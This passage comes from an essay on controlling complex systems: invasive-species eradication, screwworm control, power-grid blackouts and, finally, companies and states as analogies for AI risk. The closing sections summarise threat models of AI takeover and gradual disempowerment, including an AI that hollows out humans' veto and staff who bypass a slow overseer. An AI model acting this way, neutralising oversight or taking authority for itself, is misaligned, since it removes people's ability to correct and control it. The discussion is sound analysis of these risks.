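In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues answered that the early cats had plenty of seabirds to eat and little need for rabbits. They also reran their analysis using records of how many rabbits the rangers infected each year. The loss of the cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which population counts they used, and the virus made much less difference. But they assumed the virus had almost no effect after 2002, when the last batch expired. That left only about two years with no cats and a fully effective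 virus, which is very little data for separating the two causes. The cats and the virus probably both mattered. Sick rabbits go blind, which makes them easier to catch, so each may have made the other more effective.

Neither side thought the rangers should have left the cats alone. Cats had been killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in more than eighty years. The plan for removing the cats had mentioned the rise in rabbits as a possibility and included money for the virus, but it had not allowed for the laboratory stopping production.

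The Tasmanian and Australian governments then paid for an attempt to remove every rabbit, rat and mouse at once. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) describes how it nearly failed. Helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in June 2010, but cloud and wind grounded them for weeks, and the team went home after covering 8 per cent of the island. The bait had also killed hundreds of seabirds, some of which had eaten poisoned carcasses.

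Before the next attempt, in 2011, the team put out grated carrot carrying a different rabbit virus. The virus killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits well before the bait arrived, which left fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. The helicopters then covered the whole island with bait twice. The planners had expected more than a hundred rabbits to survive, but hunters with dogs found and killed only 13, including a litter of four. By March 2014 searchers had walked 92,000 kilometres without finding another rabbit after 2011, and the authorities declared the island clear. The project had looked like a failure in August 2010, which is one reason to be wary of lists of uncontrollable systems based only on first attempts.

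The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* reports that the tussock grass now grows to twice a person's height and that the bird species affected by the poison are returning to their former numbers. A dog still sniffs the island's cargo for rodents before it leaves Tasmania and again when it lands, and somebody will have to keep doing these checks for as long as ships visit.

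### The screwworm and the sterile fly

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow within two weeks. In the 1950s American scientists learned to raise the flies in factories and sterilise them with radiation. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male produces no offspring. A trial on Sanibel Island, Florida, failed to eliminate the flies because others kept arriving from the mainland. In 1954 the method worked on Curaçao, which is more isolated.

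Releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks. In a hypothetical region with a million wild males and a million wild females, each generation would be five times as large as the last without intervention. If officials release 9 million sterile males, only a tenth of the females mate with a fertile male, so the next generation has half a million of each sex instead of 5 million. If officials release 9 million again, sterile males outnumber wild ones by eighteen to one, and the following generation has about 130,000 of each sex. With the same release each generation, the next two have about 9,500 and 50 of each sex, and then there are probably none. Poison and hunting become less effective as the population shrinks, because the last few animals are the hardest to find.

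The same 9 million sterile males would fail against 3 million wild ones. A quarter of the females would mate with fertile males, and the next generation would have 3.75 million of each sex. In this example, the sterile males must outnumber the wild ones by more than four to one for the wild population to shrink.

The United States declared itself free of the screwworm fly in 1966, although flies kept crossing the border from Mexico and caused large outbreaks in the 1970s. It then worked with its neighbours to push the fly south, country by country, as far as the Darién Gap, at the narrow eastern end of Panama. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* describes the barrier that the United States and Panama have maintained there since, using sterile flies from a factory in Panama. Holding this short line was much cheaper than defending the whole Mexican border, but the fly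 was still common in South America, so the releases had to continue indefinitely.

In 2023 the fly got past the barrier. Officials suspect that smugglers moved infested cattle north faster than the fly could travel on its own, and that inspections had lapsed during the pandemic. The fly reached southern Mexico in late 2024, and on 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture confirmed a case in a Texas calf. Insurance Journal's *Deadly Screwworm Pest Spreads in Texas With Two New Cases* (2026) reported that the Texas cases were the first in US cattle in about 50 years.

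By 28 July there were 37 confirmed screwworm detections. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reported 116 animal cases in early November, up nearly 55 per cent in about a week, and more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases in Mexico and Central America. *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026) gave a total of 128 a few days later. *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico* (Scott, 2026) reported that cases rose during November and that three states had restrictions on moving livestock.

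*New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. The Panama factory was built to stop screwworm from crossing a narrow strip of jungle and can make roughly 100 million flies a week. A factory in southern Mexico once made about 500 million, but the authorities closed it after the region had been free of screwworm for years. The method still works, but the governments don't have enough flies to outnumber a population that now extends from Panama to Arizona.

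### Fire suppression and brittle systems

In 1996 the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued that successful control can cause failure. They wrote that when people suppress the natural variation in a system, it loses resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock without changing into something else. The danger is hard to see because control works well at first. Agencies then concentrate on doing the same job more cheaply, people build homes and businesses that depend on the control, and a disturbance that the system would once have survived becomes a disaster.

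Forest fires are their best-known example. From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to put out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. In the dry pine forests of the American West, small fires had burned every decade or so, clearing dead needles and young trees but leaving the big trees alive. Without those fires, fuel piled up and young trees grew tall enough to carry flames into the treetops. Firefighters still put out nearly all fires, but the few that escape tend to start in the hottest and windiest weather. In 2024 Mark Kreider and colleagues used simulations to argue that this selection makes the average fire more severe even without extra fuel.

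The claim does not hold for every forest. Some, including much of Yellowstone, naturally burn in rare, enormous fires, and putting out small ones makes less difference there. A hotter, drier climate also accounts for part of the recent increase in burning. Where putting out fires has done damage, people can reverse some of it by thinning the trees and lighting small fires on purpose, though the smoke and the risk that these fires will escape make them unpopular.

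Fixed fishing quotas fit Holling and Meffe's argument well because they keep the fleet's catch steady and leave the fish stock to absorb all the variation. Screwworm fits it differently, because during decades without the fly, ranchers lost the habit of checking every wound and governments gave up factories they later needed, though the fly itself became no more dangerous. Macquarie Island is a counterexample, because removing all the rabbits and rodents made the native ecosystem more resilient.

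### Adaptive management

Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters had already proposed a remedy called adaptive management, in which managers treat each policy as an experiment. They write down what rival theories predict, choose a policy that will help tell the theories apart, measure the result and revise.

Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck hunting rules using competing models of the mallard population. It began with four, which differed on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, and on how much crowding limits breeding. Each year every model predicts the next spring's count, and the agency gives more weight to those that predicted well. If two models start with equal weight and one gave the actual count three times the probability that the other did, their weights become 75 and 25 per cent. The agency then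 picks the hunting rules that do best under the weighted models, so it can act sensibly before anyone knows which model is right.

Few other projects have gone so well. Walters wrote in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and he thought two of those were well designed. Monitoring was expensive, and officials disliked admitting they did not know what would happen. An informative experiment may also require a policy that somebody expects to do harm, such as closing a fishing ground that turns out not to need it.

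The method suits ducks because officials can count them every spring and change the hunting rules every autumn, and a bad season does little lasting harm. Rangers on Macquarie Island had no similar island where they could have kept the cats and stopped releasing the virus for comparison. Canadian scientists learned from the cod collapse and now check their estimates for the errors that misled them in the 1980s, but the main fishery stayed closed for 32 years.

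## Electricity grids

Unlike the northern cod's ecosystem, an electricity grid is made up of generators, lines and switches that engineers designed and whose physics they understand. This makes the grid a good test of the idea that people can control what they build. On most days they can control it, but in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, a grid that had passed the usual safety test earlier in the day collapsed within minutes, and tens of millions of people lost power.

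### How a grid stays in balance

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to generate it at almost the moment people use it. The current in most grids repeatedly reverses direction, with a frequency of 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators spin in step with this frequency. If people switch on more appliances than the generators can supply, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

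Every power station can therefore detect a shortage by measuring the frequency at its own terminals. Its generators can respond without knowing what caused the shortage, roughly as Hayek thought people who buy tin can respond to a higher price without knowing why tin is scarce.

Engineers call the strength of a generator's automatic response its droop. With a 5 per cent droop setting, a generator would go from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5 per cent, which is 2.5 hertz on a 50 hertz grid. If the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, the generator raises its output by:

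0.1 / 2.5 = 0.04, or 4 per cent of its rating

A 500-megawatt generator adds 20 megawatts, provided it was running below its maximum. If a power station producing 1,000 megawatts fails, and the remaining generators have a combined rating of 100,000 megawatts and the same droop setting, each has to supply an extra 1 per cent of its rating. The frequency therefore settles only 0.025 hertz lower. Large generators contribute more than small ones without anyone having to negotiate the shares.

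This response takes seconds and leaves the frequency slightly low. Over the next few minutes, a central computer instructs selected generators to produce more until the frequency is back to normal. Human dispatchers then bring in other power stations so that the first ones have room to respond again. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers. This load shedding generally begins at 59.3 hertz in North America. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023), a study by the association of European grid operators, treats frequencies outside 47.5 to 51.5 hertz as a possible cause of total blackout.

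Operators must also control voltage, which varies from place to place. They do this with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each area needs its own equipment to supply and absorb it. Power lines also absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded.

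Electricity flows along every available path, so when a line fails, its load immediately shifts to the others. Operators therefore follow a rule called N-1, which requires that the grid can survive the loss of any single line or generator. After a failure, North American operators have 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another.

### The North American blackout of August 2003

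On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio, and estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

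Two software problems hid the trouble. Shortly after noon, a program that the regional coordinator used to check the grid gave bad results because of an outdated entry. An analyst corrected the entry but forgot to switch the program's automatic timer back on before going to lunch. Then, at 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without warning the operators. When the computer running it failed, a backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first computer and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. The operators assumed there were no problems because they saw no alarms.

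At 3:05 p.m. the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a major line touched an overgrown tree and shut down, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its safe load. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know the line was out. Two more lines hit trees at 3:32 and 3:41. Staff at a neighbouring company and at the regional coordinator phoned to warn the operators, who discounted some of the warnings because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

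The N-1 rule works best when failures are independent. The three line failures were linked because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under all three lines. Rating agencies made a similar mistake before 2008 when they underestimated how likely home loans were to default together.

Smaller lines then overloaded and began to fail. The task force calculates that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, could still have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic way to do this when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to do it manually. At 4:05:57 another major line shut down, this time without touching a tree. Relays disconnect a line when its current and voltage indicate a short circuit, and a severe overload can produce nearly the same readings.

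The same thing happened on line after line, so relays disconnected working lines when the grid needed them most. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. By then the grid was as tightly coupled as the futures and share markets in the flash crash. The task force writes that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

The cascade stopped mostly because relays on long lines disconnected the affected area from the rest of the grid. Most of New England and the neighbouring Canadian provinces became an electrical island, a section running on its own, and kept power because supply there was close to demand. Quebec was protected because it was connected to its neighbours only by direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency. Eastern New York fared worse. The company that supplies New York City automatically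 cut off more than 40 per cent of its demand, but many generators in the region had settings that disconnected them before this load shedding could balance supply and demand.

The task force concluded that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators could have prevented the blackout. North America's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and they now cover tree trimming near major lines.

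### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Nearly 60 million people live there, and restoring power to all of them took about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's review, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, describes the outage as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

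Voltage in Spain had been unusually variable since 10:30 that morning. Around midday, power and voltage began to swing, and Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that calmed the swings but left some Spanish lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the swings. Staff had to reconnect them by hand and ran out of time. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

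Generators could have absorbed more reactive power, but wind and solar plants generally followed a rule that kept their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than they were supposed to. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that fewer large generators able to control voltage were running than on any other day in recent years. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live measurement of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what they were getting.

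At 12:32:57 plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Within 20 seconds another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz and 928 megawatts across several provinces. Plants disconnect to protect themselves from high voltage, but many of these had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain made this feedback loop more likely by allowing up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which was close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. Some plants also had protection settings that did not comply with the rules. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

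Load shedding began automatically but could not save the grid. It corrects a shortage of generation, but the original problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

Politicians and commentators quickly turned the blackout into an argument about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that it raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government rejected that criticism. Some critics blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, but UKERC quotes the investigators' finding that much more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president blames voltage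 control, not renewables. That distinction is slightly too simple, because the rule for wind and solar plants contributed to the failure of voltage control, even though these plants are technically able to help. Spain's grid operator had already requested a new rule and was awaiting the regulator's approval. Spain changed the rule in June 2025, two months after the blackout.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they could not establish why certain plants disconnected, because the owners had no recordings of the fault. Investigators in 2003 also got no useful information about the cause from 40 per cent of the generators that shut down during or after the cascade.

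### Why large blackouts are not rarer

The physicists Benjamin Carreras and David Newman and the engineer Ian Dobson have argued since about 2000 that grids tend to drift towards a state in which large blackouts are possible. Their first evidence was the sizes of past blackouts. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) explains that the sizes of North American blackouts have a power-law tail, which means that the probability of a blackout falls only slowly as size increases. For example, if doubling the size halves the chance of a blackout at least that large, then multiplying the size by ten cuts the chance to a tenth. Under an exponential distribution, by contrast, only about one blackout in 22,000 would be more than ten times the average size.

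Carreras, Dobson and Newman argue that two pressures keep a grid close to its limits. Growing demand uses up spare capacity, while blackouts prompt companies to strengthen the equipment that failed. The grid settles where these pressures balance, and a small fault can then cause a blackout of almost any size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality and often compare it to a pile of sand that grows steeper until one more grain can set off a landslide.

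With Vickie Lynch, they tested ways to prevent blackouts in a computer model of a grid. In the model, demand rises slowly, lines fail at random, overloaded lines may fail too, and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. Under one measure, lines could fail only when several were overloaded at once, as if operators could always deal with minor overloads. Small blackouts became rarer but large ones became more common. This is probably because small blackouts had been prompting upgrades, and with fewer upgrades the grid ran closer to its limits. Holling and Meffe made a similar argument about putting out small forest fires. Not every measure tested in the model had this effect on blackouts.

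Other researchers have questioned both the theory and the model. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined 19 years of North American records and found that blackouts varied with the season and that the times between them did not follow the pattern expected from a sandpile. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that power laws can also arise in systems that engineers design to withstand expected failures, because such systems remain fragile to unexpected ones. The model also leaves out voltage, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout.

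Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found in 2009 that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite better technology. The theory could explain this, but so could several other factors, such as storms or too little investment. There is strong evidence that large blackouts are more common than an exponential distribution would predict. The claim that preventing small blackouts can cause large ones depends mainly on simulations, because nobody can run the experiment on a real grid.

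### Designing a grid that people can control

Large blackouts are still unusual. UKERC quotes an estimate of one or two major ones a year worldwide. The average customer loses power for about 12 minutes a year in Germany and, excluding major storms, about two hours in the United States. Most of this is due to local faults. A 17-hour blackout once every twenty years would add only about 51 minutes to the yearly average, but that figure understates the harm, because a national blackout stops trains, phones and card payments across the country at once.

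Grids are this reliable largely because their design does not depend on predicting which part will fail. Generators respond to changes in frequency automatically, before any operator knows what happened. Under the N-1 rule, companies pay for lines and power stations that they do not need on most days. The cost is modest because one reserve can cover thousands of possible failures.

It also helps if operators can cut a grid into sections, as New England's survival in 2003 showed. But a section survives only if it has roughly enough generation of its own. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a wire broke, generation in the area dropped unexpectedly, and overloaded lines disconnected until the area was isolated. Demand there exceeded supply by so much that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed at once. Connections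 to neighbours bring help in most emergencies, but they can also spread a failure.

Operators also plan for total failure. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so each region keeps some "black start" generators that don't. Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped restart the Iberian grid in April 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025). The investigators' recommendations cover testing of black-start capability. Digital Substation, a trade publication, says this testing should be mandatory every three years.

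These measures make cascades less likely but cannot rule them out, partly because there are too many combinations of failures to check. A grid with 1,000 important components has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million groups of three. The results of these checks also change whenever demand or generation changes. Engineers check all the single failures and the pairs that seem most likely, such as two lines on the same towers.

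Automatic protection can make a failure worse, and it has to act too fast for people to step in when it does. This happened with the relays in 2003 and the plants' protection systems in 2025. Engineers also design protection with past failures in mind. North-eastern companies adopted automatic load shedding after a blackout in 1965, and it works against a moderate shortage of generation, but Spain and Portugal had no equivalent for a sudden rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's investigators now recommend updating emergency plans to deal with such a rise. In April 2026 Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed excessive voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

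## Companies and states

A company, unlike a power line, responds to the rules written for it. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil, which refined most American oil, to leave the trust that bound its companies together. The owners reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws and carried on as one business until 1911. That year the US Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies under a law that Congress had passed 21 years earlier.

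Large companies and states pursue goals, outlive their members and do more than any one person can follow, so some writers compare them to advanced AI. People have lived with them for centuries and learned to tax companies, break up monopolies, vote governments out and sue both companies and states. Whether that experience is reassuring depends on why those methods worked and whether AI would weaken them.

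### Grace's corporation argument

Katja Grace of AI Impacts used the comparison to test the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes that argument out and then puts "corporation" in place of "AI system". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Slightly shortened, the result is:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example in making money.
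2. The outcomes that superhuman corporations want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. It is hard to find a useful goal that stays harmless when something powerful pursues it to the limit. It is easy to find one that is useful for a while and ruinous later, such as maximising revenue. And nobody knows a procedure for giving a corporation exactly the goal its founders intended.
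3. Corporations with bad goals could take control of the future, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.
4. The future will therefore very likely be bad.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Many companies are superhuman in this sense at some tasks, since no individual could build an airliner. Grace admits that a couple of steps in the argument, including one about machine-learning training, do not apply to companies, but thinks they are not essential.

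The conclusion seems false. Corporations do real harm, but few people expect them to end humanity. If the premises are about as true of corporations as of AI, they aren't enough to show that AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and the original argument needs another premise. Grace suggests three reasons corporations may not be catastrophic. They consist of people, who can restrain them somewhat. They also may not be smart enough, or may not be coherent enough because their parts pursue different goals. Any of these could be right, but the argument would then have to include it, along with evidence that AI is different.

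Grace also doubts that AI will be as coherent as the argument assumes. A system that always took whatever action best served one fixed goal would have a reason to seize any resource that might help. But a system could instead act like an employee who forecasts and plans to make Walmart profitable but has no interest in manipulating everybody's brains. Such a system would share the limits that may keep corporations tolerable.

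None of this shows that AI is safe, and Grace still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome. The test also depends on a lenient view of corporations. They have had only a few centuries to cause harm, and much of the past century's warming comes from fuel that companies sold legally.

### Markets, bureaucracies and states as artificial agents

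*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on an internet forum, applies similar reasoning to markets. It argues that markets already have four properties that people fear in AI. They are superintelligent, because they produce far more goods and services than unorganised people could. They improve themselves exponentially, since world output grows that way. They are hard to align with what people want, as market failures show, and they are opaque, because nobody knows everyone who helped to make a given pencil. Because humanity has survived centuries of markets, the post concludes that these four properties together are not enough to threaten humanity's existence.

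Exponential growth can be slow or fast. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years, which gives people a generation to write new laws. Something that doubled every month would be about 17 million times as large after two years. Outproducing unorganised people is also a low standard. For control, it matters more whether a system could defeat people who had organised against it, and a market consists largely of the people who would have to organise.

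The political theorist David Runciman argued in 2023 that states and companies are artificial agents. Thomas Hobbes had called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. People built these agents to make decisions and bear the consequences for longer than a human life. A state may, for example, repay debts it took on before most of its citizens were born. Runciman credits states and companies with reducing poverty and disease, and blames them for world wars and environmental damage. He expects the future to depend less on how individuals get on with AI than on how states, companies and AI systems deal with one another.

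Cosma Shalizi, who estimated how long a computer would take to plan the Soviet economy, and the political scientist Henry Farrell made a different comparison the same year. They pointed out that people already live among huge, impersonal systems for processing information. A market reduces scattered facts about tin to a price, a bureaucracy reduces a life to the boxes on a form, and a language model condenses what millions of people have written. All three lose detail and raise political questions about who sets the terms and who benefits. The comparison fits chatbots that answer questions better than it fits AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, because agents make plans, unlike prices. Runciman's comparison fits agents better but is less comforting, given what states have done.

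### Where companies and states differ from AI

People inside an organisation can refuse to cooperate. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction.

Suppose an illegal order requires the help of 500 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order requires only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real people influence one another, and whole ministries have carried out terrible orders, so needing many people's help was never as strong a protection as the first figure suggests. But an organisation staffed mainly by AI would have much less of that protection.

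Companies also move at human speed. The East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600, probably came closer than any other corporation to the ending in Grace's rewritten argument. It took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, and by 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament passed laws to supervise it in 1773 and 1784, removed its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and took over its territory in 1858 after a rebellion. Lawmakers had time to correct early mistakes because the Company needed decades to grow and months to send a letter home. But they acted too late for the million or more people who died in the Bengal famine of 1770, when the Company went on collecting taxes. If developers could copy an AI system in minutes, people might not have decades to respond.

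Companies do well at work they can divide up, but less well when the result depends on a single insight, so they are not better than individual people at every task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. He had lost a match to a computer, Deep Blue, two years earlier.

Adding people to a group has limited value, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, and a group can always recognise its best one. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 1.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of a million is 4.9. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore adds only 1.7 standard deviations. AI developers, by contrast, can shift the whole curve by training a better model. Grace makes a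 related point about mathematics. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, society cannot solve a 10 either, so the first AI to do so overtakes both the best individuals and humanity as a whole.

These differences suggest that AI could be more dangerous than companies. Another reply is that Grace chose too mild an example, because the most powerful human organisations are states. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The United States and Russia keep enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, and have come close to using them by mistake. Companies might keep such weapons too if governments let them. If someone from a world with no organisation larger than a family asked whether it was safe to form bigger ones, an answer that described only companies would mislead them.

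Still, no state has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, and some are much easier to correct than others. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, where newspapers would report the hunger and voters could vote out a government that ignored it.

### Jenner and Treutlein's response

In a 2022 reply to Grace, the AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein suggested what the missing premise might be. They argue that developers will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, rather than asking whether an AI slightly better than the best human could take over. Corporations, they argue, have no clear way to become that powerful. A corporation employs a small fraction of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes a lot of resources.

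On this view, developers will keep going because people want things that are hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease. Competition also makes goals harder. An AI that places advertisements might win an election against human campaigners, but once the other party has one too, winning requires something stronger. Grace's picture of AI as a conventional employee, also on this view, works only for easy goals. A system that reliably did what all of humanity had failed to do would almost by definition have to find new methods, and many effective new methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

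Their argument is persuasive about where the difference lies, but they assume that AI will eventually reach the level of capability needed for a takeover. That level can rise as others become more capable too. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones but can't conquer a country alone, because other soldiers also have modern weapons. People might similarly use some AI systems to keep others in check. Whether this works would depend largely on whether those systems would side with one another instead, and on whether people improve their safeguards as fast as developers improve AI.

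Jenner and Treutlein accept that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes even without AI, though far more slowly. They also describe how, even if no AI seizes power, people might not notice that their systems were giving them worse and worse results, and could drift into a world with almost nothing of value.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors developed this kind of scenario in detail and called it gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people to work, fight, pay taxes and make decisions, so a state that mistreats its population badly enough weakens itself. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has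 ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove that need even if nobody intended harm. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, and ministries and armies face similar pressure from their rivals. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A general strike would soon leave the government unable to pay its bills. If AI companies supplied 95 per cent of the revenue instead, the government could ignore the strike, and if AI also ran the power stations and the police, the strikers would have little leverage left.

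The systems also affect one another. People might try to protect their jobs by passing laws, but companies that profit from AI could spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. AI would produce more of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for them to organise. Eventually people might not even be able to get the resources they need to survive. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not prevent this, because it could happen without the systems disobeying anyone or cooperating against people.

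*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, applies the idea to ordinary work. A person working with AI may produce work that reflects human values less well than work done without it. If people who work with AI are also more efficient, they will displace those who don't, and a growing share of important work will depart from what people value. The study distinguishes this from Kulveit's scenario, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions.

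Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of the theory, since their governments can fund themselves with little tax on people's work. Several Gulf monarchies fit it, giving citizens generous benefits but little say over who governs. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Even the Gulf states rely on people, many of them foreigners, to pump the oil and guard the palaces, so they cannot show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

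Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They no longer work or fight, yet in most rich democracies they are among the best-protected groups, because they vote. People can therefore keep deliberate control even when nobody needs their labour. But workers also have reasons to protect pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Voting would be much less certain to protect a whole population whose labour nobody needed.

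### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, with plenty of checks and balances between them. He observes that an individual is already powerless against a society that unites against him, but that societies rarely do so. This is a good answer to fears of an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit's argument requires only that owners who let their AI act freely do better than owners who insist on approving each step. Widespread ownership could even strengthen the pressure to let AI act freely, because more owners would be competing. Cowen's first question is harder to dismiss, because people can lose only as much control as they had.

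*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. This may be wrong because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, all of which mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt. Disempowerment might therefore slow the technology that causes it, in a negative feedback loop. The loop would have to act early, though, while people can still cause such disruption.

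*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a well-specified goal of human welfare could bring about the same end state without any competition. Each time people stop to review or reverse a decision, they delay something that the AI calculates would benefit them, so it treats their power to overrule it as an obstacle. The AI then has a reason to leave them a formal veto that no longer has any force. If this is right, merging all the AI companies into one would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

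Kulveit and his co-authors propose a progressive tax on revenue from AI, rules that require human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A country that adopted such measures would give an advantage to countries that did not, as with cuts in emissions. There was still no such plan in December 2026, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AI take charge. He thinks most of their leaders know that people do not want this but have no better solution. He considers every alternative to letting AI take charge worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

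### Aguirre's slow chief executive

People who keep formal authority over AI may be too slow to exercise it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, illustrates this in *Control Inversion* (2025) with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. In a retelling by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 435* (2025), several working weeks pass in the company whenever the chief executive sleeps. The staff mean well but cannot keep waiting for instructions, so they find bureaucratic ways around the chief executive and move as much authority as they can to themselves.

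Suppose that a company's 1,000 employees live 50 times as fast as its chief executive. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Suppose also that each employee has one question a week for the chief executive, and that each answer takes five minutes. A chief executive who lived at the same speed as the staff could answer 480 questions in a 40-hour week. The slower one takes 250 minutes of the staff's time to answer each question, and so answers fewer than ten. The staff must decide the remaining questions, more than 990 of them, themselves or leave them undecided.

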